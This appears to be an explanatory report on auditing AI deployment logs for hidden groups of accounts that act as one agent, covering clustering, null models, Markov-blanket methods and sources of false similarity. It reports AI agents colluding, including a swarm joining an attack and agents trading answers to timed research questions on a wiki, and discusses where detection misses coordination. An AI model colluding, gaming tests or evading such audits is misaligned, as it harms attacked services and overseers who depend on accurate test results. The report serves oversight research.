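# False agent boundaries in large interaction logs: how audits could avoid finding groups that are not there

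## What an audit for hidden agents looks for, and the two ways it can fail

Companies that run AI systems keep records of how people and programs use them, called deployment logs. These list messages, tool calls, accounts and times. (A tool call is a model's request to do something outside the conversation, such as searching the web or running code.) Safety teams read these logs for misuse. Some researchers propose also searching whole logs for sets of accounts, sessions or processes that together behave like one goal-seeking agent. Foresight Institute's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* describes one such project, led by Gunnar Zarncke, the founder of a German nonprofit for AI alignment research. The project aims to find agents inside a complex system without assuming them in advance, and to give regulators a way to detect them without relying on the designers' descriptions.

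In the AI industry, an agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in steps. The proposed audits look for agents in a broader sense, meaning anything that acts as a unit to pursue some outcome, whether or not anyone set it up that way. A thousand industry agents could be one agent in this broader sense, a thousand, or none. The question became more practical in July 2026, when, according to Redwood Research, about 700 supposedly isolated AI agents joined one attack on the company Hugging Face.

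Grouping methods produce groups from almost any data, including random data, so an audit can report an agent that does not exist. It can also miss a real agent or group it with unrelated participants.

### From a log to a set of groups

Here is a small invented log, with twelve records from six accounts.

| Record | Time | Account | Model | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:05 | A | large | web search |
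| 2 | 09:00:20 | B | large | web search |
| 3 | 09:00:40 | C | small | web search |
| 4 | 09:14:10 | A | large | code runner |
| 5 | 09:14:30 | B | large | code runner |
| 6 | 09:20:00 | D | small | email |
| 7 | 09:20:25 | E | small | email |
| 8 | 09:31:00 | A | large | file upload |
| 9 | 09:31:15 | B | large | file upload |
| 10 | 09:40:00 | F | small | web search |
| 11 | 09:52:00 | D | small | calendar |
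| 12 | 09:52:40 | E | small | calendar |

An analyst needs a rule for when two accounts resemble each other. Suppose the rule is that both called the same tool within a minute of each other. A and B did so three times, D and E twice, and C once with each of A and B. We can represent this as a network, in which each account is a node and each pair that meets the rule is joined by a link. The links are A–B, A–C, B–C and D–E. A node's degree is its number of links, so A has degree 2, D has degree 1 and F has degree 0.

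A grouping method then divides all the nodes into groups that do not overlap. This division is called a partition, and the natural one here is {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}. Network scientists call a group a community when its members are more densely linked to each other than to the rest of the network. Anyone can see the communities among six nodes, but finding them in a log with millions of accounts takes an algorithm, and the algorithm will return a partition even if the log contains no communities.

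The partition also depends on the rule for drawing links. If the analyst requires two coincidences for a link, C drops out of the first group, leaving {A, B}.

Suppose one operator has split a single job between accounts A and B. D and E belong to strangers who installed the same scheduling app, which sends reminders at fixed times. C happened to search the web at a busy moment. F belongs to a shop whose customers all reach the model through the shop's chatbot. The first partition then correctly puts A and B together as one agent, but it wrongly adds C to them and also pairs D with E, which do nothing together.

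### Why the account need not be the unit that acts

In real logs, too, the recorded names do not match the actors one to one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to trace a harmful agent back to the account behind it. The paper assumes that the company hosting the model stores the input, output, time, session identifier and account for each call. The company does not see the operator's own software or what the agent does elsewhere. The account is a poor guide to the number of actors, because one operator runs many agents at once and a single task can spawn several agents and sessions.

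Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers real examples. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) examined nine days of its public data and found that 3,734 of 27,269 agents (13.7%) shared naming patterns, posting times or duplicate text in ways that fit a common owner. In the largest operation, 136 agent names posted the same text 2,411 times. The data does not include the owners, so common ownership is an inference, though a strong one for those 136 names.

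A developer can also build a product on one account and serve thousands of unrelated people through it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, partly so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for everyone else. Many accounts run by one operator can also carry requests from unrelated people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed unrelated customers' requests into their traffic.

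Delegation causes another problem. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but omits the first agent. An auditor who relies only on the log will blame the component that acted last.

An agent boundary is the line an analyst draws between the parts of a system that belong to one agent and everything else. In the invented log, the right boundary includes A and B but not C. Account names are also a kind of boundary, but they exist for billing and access, so the auditor has to draw a separate one.

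The boundary should enclose an optimizing subsystem, a set of parts whose joint behaviour pushes toward some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter version called functional agency. A system has functional agency if it acts toward some objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts to maintain its performance when that relation changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it heats and cools by fixed thresholds and has no model of outcomes. The paper also argues that a collection of fairly simple parts can have functional agency as a whole, and this possibility makes a search across accounts worth considering. It is a position paper that bases its case for collective agency on mechanisms from other fields rather than measurements of deployed systems.

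The two pairs of accounts in the invented log differ in whether one account would adjust if the other were blocked. If the provider blocked account A, the operator's software would presumably shift A's work to B, whereas blocking D would not stop account E from sending its usual reminders.

### The four steps

An audit that starts from a raw log and ends with a reported agent has to do four things:

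1. Measure similarity: choose a rule for how alike two accounts, sessions or processes are, and apply it to every pair.
2. Group: divide the resulting network into candidate groups.
3. Test the groups: check whether chance could have produced groups this strong.
4. Decide whether a group is an agent: check whether the members pursue an outcome together or merely resemble each other.

To test whether a pattern could be due to chance, an analyst needs a null model, which generates data that keeps chosen features of the real data and randomizes the rest. For the invented log, the analyst could keep every time and tool in place and shuffle the account names across the twelve records. In each shuffled log, the accounts are unrelated but the busy moments remain.

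The analyst then finds the share of shuffled logs that look at least as striking as the real one. This share is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null model were true. A's three records and B's three records can be dealt over the twelve places in 18,480 ways, and 512 of these produce three or more coincidences between A and B, so the p-value is 512/18,480, or about 0.028. Many fields treat anything below 0.05 as "statistically significant", so A and B pass the test.

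D and E also pass the test. For them, 126 of 2,970 arrangements give two or more coincidences, a p-value of about 0.042. The test worked correctly, because the same app drives both accounts and their timing is not accidental. But the null model describes accounts with no connection, so rejecting it does not identify the connection. A p-value of 0.042 also does not mean there is a 4.2% chance that D and E are unrelated, though it is often misread that way. And the analyst looked at these pairs because they stood out among the fifteen possible pairs, so both p-values overstate the evidence.

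Deciding what kind of group has passed the test is therefore a separate task. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) uses controlled guessing games to study a version of this question, asking when a set of AI agents is merely a collection of individuals and when it is an integrated collective.

### How far anyone has got on real data

As of December 2026, no published audit appears to have carried out all four steps on real AI logs. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) comes closest, and is instructive mainly because its analysis encountered both kinds of error on the same data.

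The data come from a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, documents how AI agents that signed themselves as OpenAI's used the wiki in May and June 2026 to pass each other answers to timed research questions. The investigators also had to decide whether these agents belonged to the same swarm as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Relying on judgement, they believe the two swarms were separate.

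Murtuza wanted to measure the coordination. The test collected pairs of edits made to the same page within a time window, counted the pairs made by two different agents, and compared that count with the counts after shuffling the agents' names. The first run gave a p-value of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of collusion but was an artefact. The code had discarded all pairs by the same agent before the test began, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were between different agents. Shuffling the names could only lower that count, so the test would have given a significant result for any wiki.

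Murtuza rebuilt the set of pairs without using the names, and left out eight heavily edited general pages and agents with fewer than five edits. In the new set, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs were between different agents. This differed significantly from chance, but in the opposite direction, because agents followed up their own edits more often than in the shuffled data. In the full data, 4,320 of the 13,692 edits contained the vocabulary the agents used to relay information, and the investigators had read and quoted the messages. Taken alone, the corrected result would still suggest that the agents worked by themselves, because long solo editing sessions outweighed the relaying in the overall count. Murtuza adds that a test this simple has limited power to detect moderate coordination among 606 agents.

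Even the corrected analysis is not an audit for hidden agents. Murtuza treats each signed name as one agent from the start, and the one clustering exercise sorts the names by role. Murtuza does not examine whether some of those names formed a single agent.

### Two errors and who pays for them

An audit can report an agent where there is none, or it can miss a real agent. Merging is a mixed case. If A and B form a real agent and the audit reports the group {A, B, C}, it has found the agent but wrongly included C. If it reports two separate agents as one, it misses that they are distinct and may have different aims.

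A false report harms users first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the company Belo lost more than 60 accounts for 15 hours that April, with no explanation beyond a vague notice about usage policy. The only apparent reason afterwards was a false positive. Belo was a declared organization, not a group assembled by an algorithm, but being locked out of work would affect employees in much the same way in either case. It is hard to know how often providers make such mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. These figures cover bans of every kind, and there were too few appeals to calculate an error rate.

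A missed agent harms other people, such as the people who run a service it attacks, a volunteer who spends weeks deleting its messages from a wiki, or a developer who trusts test results that the developer's models obtained by sharing answers. These people usually have no access to the log and no say in how sensitive the audit is.

Zarncke considers overlooking an agent more dangerous than raising a false alarm. The context is human intuition, which readily finds agents where there are none, as when our ancestors saw intent in nature. The point applies fairly well to audits, because a false alarm wastes some effort but can be corrected, whereas a capable agent that goes unnoticed may do irreversible damage.

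False alarms can also lead an audit to miss real agents. Suppose a provider tests 10,000 candidate groups, of which ten are real agents, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Even if the test catches all ten, it will flag about 500 groups that aren't agents, so only about one in fifty flagged groups will be real. Investigators may well stop looking carefully before they reach one.

Even a precise audit can produce many false flags when the log is large. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flagged 115,232 of 174,458 Moltbook agents as puppets, meaning coordinated inauthentic accounts, and a manual check of 200 of them confirmed 94%. If that rate holds for all the flagged agents, about 6,900 of the flags were wrong. Any one of four signals was enough for a flag. Only one of them, posting in the same thread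 within seconds, always required several accounts to act together, and it accounted for just 27 agents.

Zarncke's preference for too many alarms over too few is reasonable if a human investigator reviews each flagged group and can dismiss the report, at least while the investigators can keep up. It is much harder to defend when a report leads straight to a block. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns developers that the company currently cannot unblock an individual user identifier, and that a whole organization can lose access after repeated violations.

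## Proposed methods for finding agents in unlabelled data

Researchers have proposed several ways to find agents, or at least separate objects, in data that does not mark the boundaries between them. Four of these methods are directly relevant to an audit. Two have been run on simulations and two exist only as theory; none has a published trial on deployment logs. Each method either searches through many possible groupings or leaves that search to the user.

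### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

Zarncke's method takes a table of numbers in which each row is a moment and each column a variable, such as a sensor reading or a motor setting. Zarncke leaves the columns unnamed because labelling one "player 1's position" already assumes that player 1 exists and that the position belongs to it.

The method groups variables by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

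I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values, and the result is in bits. Suppose two accounts are each active in half of all minutes. Their mutual information is 1 bit if they are always active in the same minutes, and 0 if their activity is unrelated. The result does not depend on why two variables move together.

The method then checks each group for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the blanket would consist of the sensor readings and motor commands. The inside would include the robot's map of the room, and the outside would include the furniture. The map and the furniture affect each other only through those readings and commands.

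The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Drop the variables that show too little activity.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters by mutual information. The algorithm starts with every variable on its own and keeps joining the most similar clusters until N remain.
3. Test each cluster for a Markov blanket, allowing a small leakage ε.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and go back to step 2.
5. Label the variables of each cluster as sensory (inputs), active (outputs) or internal, and everything else as external.

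The test in step 3 looks one moment ahead. Write In and Out for the internal and external variables, S and A for the sensory and active ones, and a prime for a variable's next value. The blanket is perfect if

p(In′, Out′ | In, S, A) = p(In′ | In, S, A) · p(Out′ | In, S, A)

In words, for an observer who already knows the cluster's present state, seeing what happens next outside gives no further help in predicting what happens next inside. Zarncke points out that every real boundary leaks, and has to, or the agent could never learn or communicate. The method therefore accepts a cluster when the remaining mutual information is small enough:

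I(In′; Out′ | In, S, A) ≤ ε

Zarncke tried this on simulated controllers, simple machines that switch between a few states in a shared environment. When agents interacted or shared resources, the method quickly merged them into one. This happens because of steps 3 and 4. Interaction leaks information across the boundary, so the test fails and the method reduces the number of clusters, which joins two of them. The same could happen to two AI agents that negotiate with each other.

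Variables that rarely changed during the recording were mislabelled, and Zarncke rewrote the simulated machines to remove the rare changes. Investigators cannot do that with a real log, and an agent that seldom acts may be the one they want to find.

Zarncke reports no trial on data without agents, but a simple example shows what should happen. Suppose six people each toss a coin once a minute, and the method starts with N = 3. The clustering algorithm always returns N clusters, so here it returns three. Each passes the blanket test, which checks for separation, because independent coins leak nothing to one another. The method therefore reports three agents. In a short recording, chance resemblances would push the measured leakage above zero. If it rose above ε, the method would merge the coins into larger groups and try again. An extra rule could throw out clusters that exchange no information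 with their surroundings, but the procedure Zarncke describes has no such rule.

Zarncke says the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data. The computation required grows very rapidly with the number of variables, and the method needs data from inside an agent, which deployment logs usually lack. Foresight Institute describes a further aim, to learn the discovered agents' goals and how they influence each other. Zarncke has sketched formulas for this but did not include them in the published code.

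### One agent or many solar panels?

The method can count separate machines as one agent if they behave identically. Zarncke gives the example of solar panels that stand apart, never communicate, and respond to sunlight in the same way. The method puts them all in one cluster, and the blanket test confirms the cluster as a single agent. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense.

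The clustering step puts the panels in one cluster before the blanket test begins, because their signals are identical and so share as much information as two signals can. The test then checks whether that cluster is separate from the rest of the world, but not whether it could be divided into smaller clusters that are just as separate.

One argument for accepting the result is that a single rule predicts every panel, and changing how the panels behave means changing one design. The same holds for a thousand copies of an AI model with the same instructions. If a certain message would lead one copy to attack a website, it would probably lead the others to do so too, so it helps a safety team to know that the copies all follow one policy (one rule for turning inputs into actions).

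But following one policy does not make the panels one optimizing subsystem. If someone covers a panel with a sheet, the others do not work harder to make up for it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes calling a group a collective agent when its joint actions make sense as rational and goal-directed. In an open field, that criterion cannot settle whether the panels are a collective agent, because maximizing the total power and maximizing each panel's own power require the same movements. The two goals can require different movements when one panel shades another. A collective agent would tilt the front panel out of the way if that increased the total, whereas independent panels would not. An experimenter could create such a conflict, and *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents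 in causal terms that suit such experiments, but Zarncke's method relies only on observation.

Merging the panels is therefore an error if the audit report implies that they work together, but correct if it claims only that many accounts follow the same policy. Accounts D and E in the invented log, whose owners had only installed the same app, follow the same policy without working together.

### Choosing a scale by effective information

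*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning*, a working draft from February 2026, first chooses how coarsely to describe a system and then looks for agents in it. It chooses the description with the highest effective information, which is the number of bits the starting state reveals about the next one when the system is equally likely to start in any of its states.

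A hypothetical faulty lamp has four states: off, dim, medium and bright. If it is off, it stays off, and if it is lit, it flickers at random between the other three.

| From | to dim | to medium | to bright | to off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dim | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| medium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| bright | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Effective information is the uncertainty of the average row minus the average uncertainty of the rows. The uncertainty of a row is −Σ p · log₂ p. The average row has 1/4 in every column, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. Each of the three lit rows has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty and the off row has none, so the average is about 1.19 bits. The effective information is therefore about 0.81 bits.

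If we merge the three lit states into one state, "on", then on leads to on, off leads to off, and the effective information rises to exactly 1 bit. Such a gain from a coarser description is called causal emergence. It occurs here because merging removes the flicker, which was pure noise.

The draft's method then computes effective information for candidate ways of merging states and picks the best one. At that scale, it looks for a network of subsystems exchanging messages that would reproduce the observed behaviour. Clusters in this network with many connections inside and few to the outside are classified as agents.

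The argument for the last step relies on natural selection or a similar process. The draft argues that systems that control their own future tend to persist, and that a system controls its future best when it has a clean boundary. It concludes that, for systems under selection pressure, the scale with the most effective information should be the scale at which Markov blankets form. The draft does not prove that the two scales match, and it contains no data and no test on a system without agents.

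The lamp is such a system. Its effective information peaks at the coarser scale, yet nothing in it pursues a goal. One could defend the draft by saying that nobody has selected the lamp for persistence, but then an auditor would need to know which parts of a log have been under selection before using the method, and the log does not record that.

The draft's example, a matrix for a system with four states, shows how much the choice of score matters. States 1 and 3 always lead to state 2 or 4, and states 2 and 4 always lead to 1 or 3. Merging them into two pairs gives a perfectly predictable alternation, which scores 1 bit. The original four states are noisier but score about 1.23 bits, and no merged version scores higher. The maximum is 1 bit for a description with two states and 2 bits for one with four, so the raw score favours more detailed descriptions. Dividing each score by its maximum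 puts the pairs ahead, 1 to 0.62.

This procedure also searches over ways of merging states, over networks, and over clusters. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten in 115,975. A log of 20 accounts, each either active or idle, has over a million joint states. The last search looks for dense clusters, which occur even in random networks. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) describes systems whose emergence spreads over several scales, which makes it harder to choose one. An audit that kept only the best scale could find a company-wide agent and miss those inside it, or the reverse.

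### Dynamic Markov blanket detection

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, propose an algorithm for finding objects whose boundaries can move. It takes measurements of many small elements over time, and the user chooses how many objects to allow for. The algorithm labels each element at each moment as environment, boundary of an object, or inside of an object, and fits simple equations for how these three parts affect each other. An element's label can change, but it cannot go from inside to environment without first becoming boundary.

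The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and fitting the equations. Its result depends on where it starts, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the run with the best score. A closer fit improves the score, and greater complexity worsens it.

All four demonstrations use simulations. On a burning fuse, the algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object until it went out. Some lower-scoring runs chose the burned stretch behind the flame instead. On Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that knock into each other, it commonly found two answers. In one, the moving balls are the object, whichever side they are on. In the other, the moving ball is the object on one side and the environment on the other, and the still balls are the boundary. Beck and Ramstead think both match how people see the toy. An auditor who got two such answers from one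 log would have to decide which set of agents to report.

In a simulated cell, the algorithm could label up to 11 objects but labelled five, so it does not automatically fill every slot. One of the five was the disordered state before the cell formed.

The Lorenz attractor comes closest to a test without agents. It is a single point that moves chaotically according to three equations, circling one region and then another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one region, "environment" near the other, and "boundary" in between. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as the discovery of a phase transition, which is a reasonable summary of the motion. But the result also shows that an "object" in the output need not have an inside, let alone be an agent. They say that the labels have no metaphysical significance and are good if they help to predict and compress the data.

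### Causal blankets

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, object that the usual Markov blanket condition treats inside and outside alike, so it cannot show which way influence runs. They also object that it rules out some ordinary memories. If an agent remembers an event that affects neither its present inputs nor its present actions, its inside shares information with the outside that the blanket does not carry. Zarncke's condition largely avoids the memory problem because it takes the agent's present internal state as known.

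The input to their method is a pair of processes, X and Y, that the user has already separated, such as a suspected agent and everything else. The output is a pair of summaries. The active summary keeps only those differences in X's past that change the prediction of Y's next step, and the sensory summary does the same in the other direction. To build the active summary, one groups together all histories of X that lead to the same forecast for Y:

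x ≡ x̃ if p(y′ | x, y) = p(y′ | x̃, y) for every history y and every next value y′

Rosas and colleagues prove that every division into two processes has exactly one causal blanket, up to relabelling, so finding a blanket is not evidence that the division is a good one. Their demonstration consists of proofs and one example worked out on paper.

They instead propose measuring misfit by the mutual information between the next steps of X and Y, given both pasts. A high value means the two sides are linked in a way the blanket does not account for. The link may be synergy, which is information that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone, or it may only reflect coarse sampling. If accounts respond to each other within seconds but the log records times only to the minute, cause and effect appear simultaneous.

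A low misfit does not prove that there is an agent either. Two independent coins have a misfit of zero because neither affects the other. An auditor would also have to check how much the two sides influence each other, which Rosas and colleagues measure separately.

The method has no clustering step, so someone has to supply the division. Six accounts can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and 20 accounts in 524,287 ways. An auditor who tried every split and kept the one with the lowest misfit would be searching, just as Zarncke's algorithm does.

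### Are agent boundaries Markov blankets at all?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for diagrams that connect variables with arrows. In these diagrams, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used blankets to mark the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings, as part of a theory called the free energy principle.

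Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this second use mistakes a feature of the model for a feature of the system being modelled. Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the same neurons in the spine. If one takes the brain's command as the inside, the hammer becomes part of the blanket because it is another cause of the same effect. Yet nobody would count the hammer as part of the patient's boundary. Choosing the spinal neurons as the inside creates a similar problem, because a stranger who kicks the leg then becomes part of the blanket.

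The location of a blanket also depends on what the modeller includes. Bruineberg and colleagues re-examine a 2013 simulation of particles in which Friston found a cell-like boundary. His procedure took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside of the "agent" and then traced the blanket around them, so the blanket again depended on a clustering step. Friston had fixed the number eight in advance, and he counted electrochemical influences but not the mechanical forces that were also in the simulation.

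Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both uses involve the same mathematical object in different settings, and that blankets are tools for modelling boundaries and should be judged by how well the models fit. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful and agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from blankets used as tools. Ramstead's reply is a fair defence of the science, but an auditor needs more than a useful model of a log before telling a regulator that an agent exists.

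Another objection is that agents can move. If an animal goes left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed set of places will contain the animal and nothing else. Similarly, if an operator shifts work from a blocked account to a new one, no fixed set of accounts is the agent. Defenders answer that a blanket can consist of quantities that travel with the agent, such as the temperature of its skin wherever the skin is. That works in principle, but someone still has to find those quantities in the data. Beck and Ramstead's changing labels are one attempt to do this.

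Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) challenges the assumption that a blanket arises whenever inside and outside have no direct link. Other critics say that some interesting systems have no blanket. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, answers them by citing a proof that, as systems grow larger, nearly all of them have approximate blankets. The two positions are compatible, since exact blankets can be rare even if nearly all large systems have approximate ones.

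If nearly every large system contains approximate blankets, as this defence claims, then finding one in a large log is weak evidence of an agent. The result also depends heavily on how much leakage the auditor allows. Beck and Ramstead accept that a blanket by itself shows only that one could divide the system there. They choose the division that gives the simplest overall description.

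## How turning a log into a network creates false similarity

Analysts usually start with a table that has a row for each account and a column for each item. An item is anything several accounts can use, such as a link, a tool or a five-minute slot in the day. Analysts then turn the table into a network of accounts, and this step can make unrelated accounts look alike. Most of the evidence about such errors comes from Twitter, where researchers have long searched for accounts that secretly work together. AI logs add further problems because many accounts rely on the same few models.

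### From accounts and items to a network

Suppose three accounts, P, Q and R, ask a model to open web pages, and the log records how often the model opened each of three sites for each account.

| Account | Encyclopedia | Small forum | Weather site |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 3 | 0 | 1 |

An analyst can draw this as a network with two kinds of nodes, accounts and sites, and link each account to the sites it used. To get a network of accounts only, the analyst links any two accounts that used the same site, a step called projection. All three accounts opened the encyclopedia, so projection links all three. In a large log, if 1,000 accounts used the same site, projection links every pair of them, producing 499,500 links. One popular site can therefore make its users look like a tightly knit group.

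Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 125 studies and found that most network methods simply count the actions two accounts have in common. A widely used alternative, TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare items. In the version that Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) use in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, the analyst multiplies each count by

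ln(1 + N / n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. The weights here are 0.69 for the encyclopedia, 0.92 for the forum and 1.39 for the weather site. P's row becomes (2.08, 1.83, 0), Q's becomes (0.69, 1.83, 0) and R's becomes (2.08, 0, 1.39).

The analyst then computes the cosine similarity of each pair of rows:

s = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two rows item by item and adds the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the rows, so that accounts don't score higher just because their counts are larger. The result is 1 if two accounts used the same items in the same proportions, and 0 if they shared no items. For P and Q it is (2.08 × 0.69 + 1.83 × 1.83) / (2.77 × 1.96), or about 0.88.

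| Pair | Similarity from raw counts | Similarity with TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| P and R | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Q and R | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The weights help, but P and R still score 0.62 when all they share is the encyclopedia. If the analyst keeps every link above 0.6, P is linked to both Q and R, and all three accounts end up in one connected group. Fixed cut-offs like this are common in the studies reviewed by Mannocci and colleagues, who add that the field still lacks well-defined null models for judging whether a similarity is surprising.

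### Activity, popularity, working hours and events

Busy accounts look alike for the same reason that long runs of dice rolls do. If two people each roll a die ten times, their tallies will usually differ a good deal, but after 500 rolls each, the tallies will have nearly the same proportions. In the same way, as two accounts draw more from the same pool of popular items, the proportions in their rows converge. Dividing each row by its length doesn't remove this similarity, because it leaves the proportions unchanged.

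What counts as popular also depends on the platform. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, tested several kinds of similarity on about 793,000 videos. Synchronized posting and identical hashtag sequences revealed suspicious groups, but similar spoken text and building on the same person's videos did not, probably because TikTok users routinely reuse and remix each other's material.

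Shared working hours also create coincidences. Suppose two unrelated accounts each send 48 requests a day, in 48 different minutes. If the requests were spread over 24 hours, they would be active in the same minute 1.6 times a day on average. If both owners work the same eight hours, the average rises to 4.8. An analyst who sees five shared minutes in a day and compares them with the 24-hour pattern gets a p-value of about 0.02, although five is normal for two people with the same hours.

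Events have a similar effect over shorter periods. Luceri and colleagues treat very high similarity as a sign of coordination, particularly when outside events are unlikely to explain it. Yet their data cover two months of a US presidential campaign, including Kamala Harris's nomination and a televised debate. In an AI log, an outage could make thousands of customers' programs retry at the same moment, and a new model's release could make thousands switch in the same week.

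### What AI agents share without communicating

AI agents often run on schedules that come with their software. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) studied two weeks of posts and comments by 55,932 agents on Moltbook. The OpenClaw software behind these agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Suppose 1,000 unrelated agents each wake exactly every four hours, starting at random moments. About one pair in 120 will happen to wake within a minute of each other, and will do so every time, which gives roughly 4,200 pairs with matched timing and no connection. Schedules tied to round clock times create even more matches. *Autoreflection* (2026) treats posting exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, as a mark of automation, and all agents on such a schedule act at the same time.

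Software can also supply the content. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a scheduler woke each agent about every 20 minutes to follow the same seven steps from a shared instruction file. On the public site, Moltbook, Li found talk of "my human" in 17.2% of early content and traced it to an instruction file that the site gives to agents. An audit that linked accounts by distinctive phrases could have put a large part of the site into one group.

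The same data contain a more convincing case of coordination, which comparing texts would have missed. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, and when several of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four. But comments from different accounts in this group had an average similarity of only 0.16 (1 means identical), compared with 0.26 among an ordinary account's own comments. Li acknowledges that this low similarity is evidence against a single operator, though one person using varied prompts could also have produced it.

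Many agents also share a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Two accounts that use the same model can therefore give similar answers without communicating. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 estimation questions to 15 models and collected 2.5 million answers from copies that had not communicated. The errors of two copies of one model had a correlation of 0.906, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For two different models, the correlation was 0.591.

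This similarity disappeared when the researchers compared each answer with the model's average answer to the same question in the same run. The remaining correlation between copies in a team was between −0.010 and 0.032, as expected for independent answers. Comparing within the same run mattered because some runs used a different version of the prompt. When the researchers ignored that difference, the correlation for one model reached 0.65. Shared instructions can therefore make copies seem to influence each other. In deployed products, these instructions are often in a system prompt, which a developer places before every conversation.

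When copies in the experiment did communicate, seeing each other's answers over three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%. An auditor could in principle detect this by comparing the team's answers with those of copies of the same model that had answered the same question alone. Comparing them with random answers would flag every team, including those that had never communicated.

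### How often different models agree

Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Whatever explains this agreement, it would not connect the customers who use the two models.

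Random picking is a weak standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often an attractive one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by using other models to estimate how strongly each question attracts a particular wrong answer. Across 38 models, agreement was still higher than expected after this correction. The average excess ranged from 0.167 for pairs of models that write most alike to 0.086 for pairs that write least alike, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

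The amount of agreement varies with the task and the models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. When models judged which of two answers was better, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and models whose weights anyone can download. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports 0.90 among the weaker models in its test and 0.12 between the two best, Claude and Gemini. An auditor therefore has to measure agreement for the models and tasks in the log, rather than apply one standard correction for shared models.

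A dispute about written answers shows that whether a similarity score seems high depends on what it is compared with. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. These figures looked remarkable because answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

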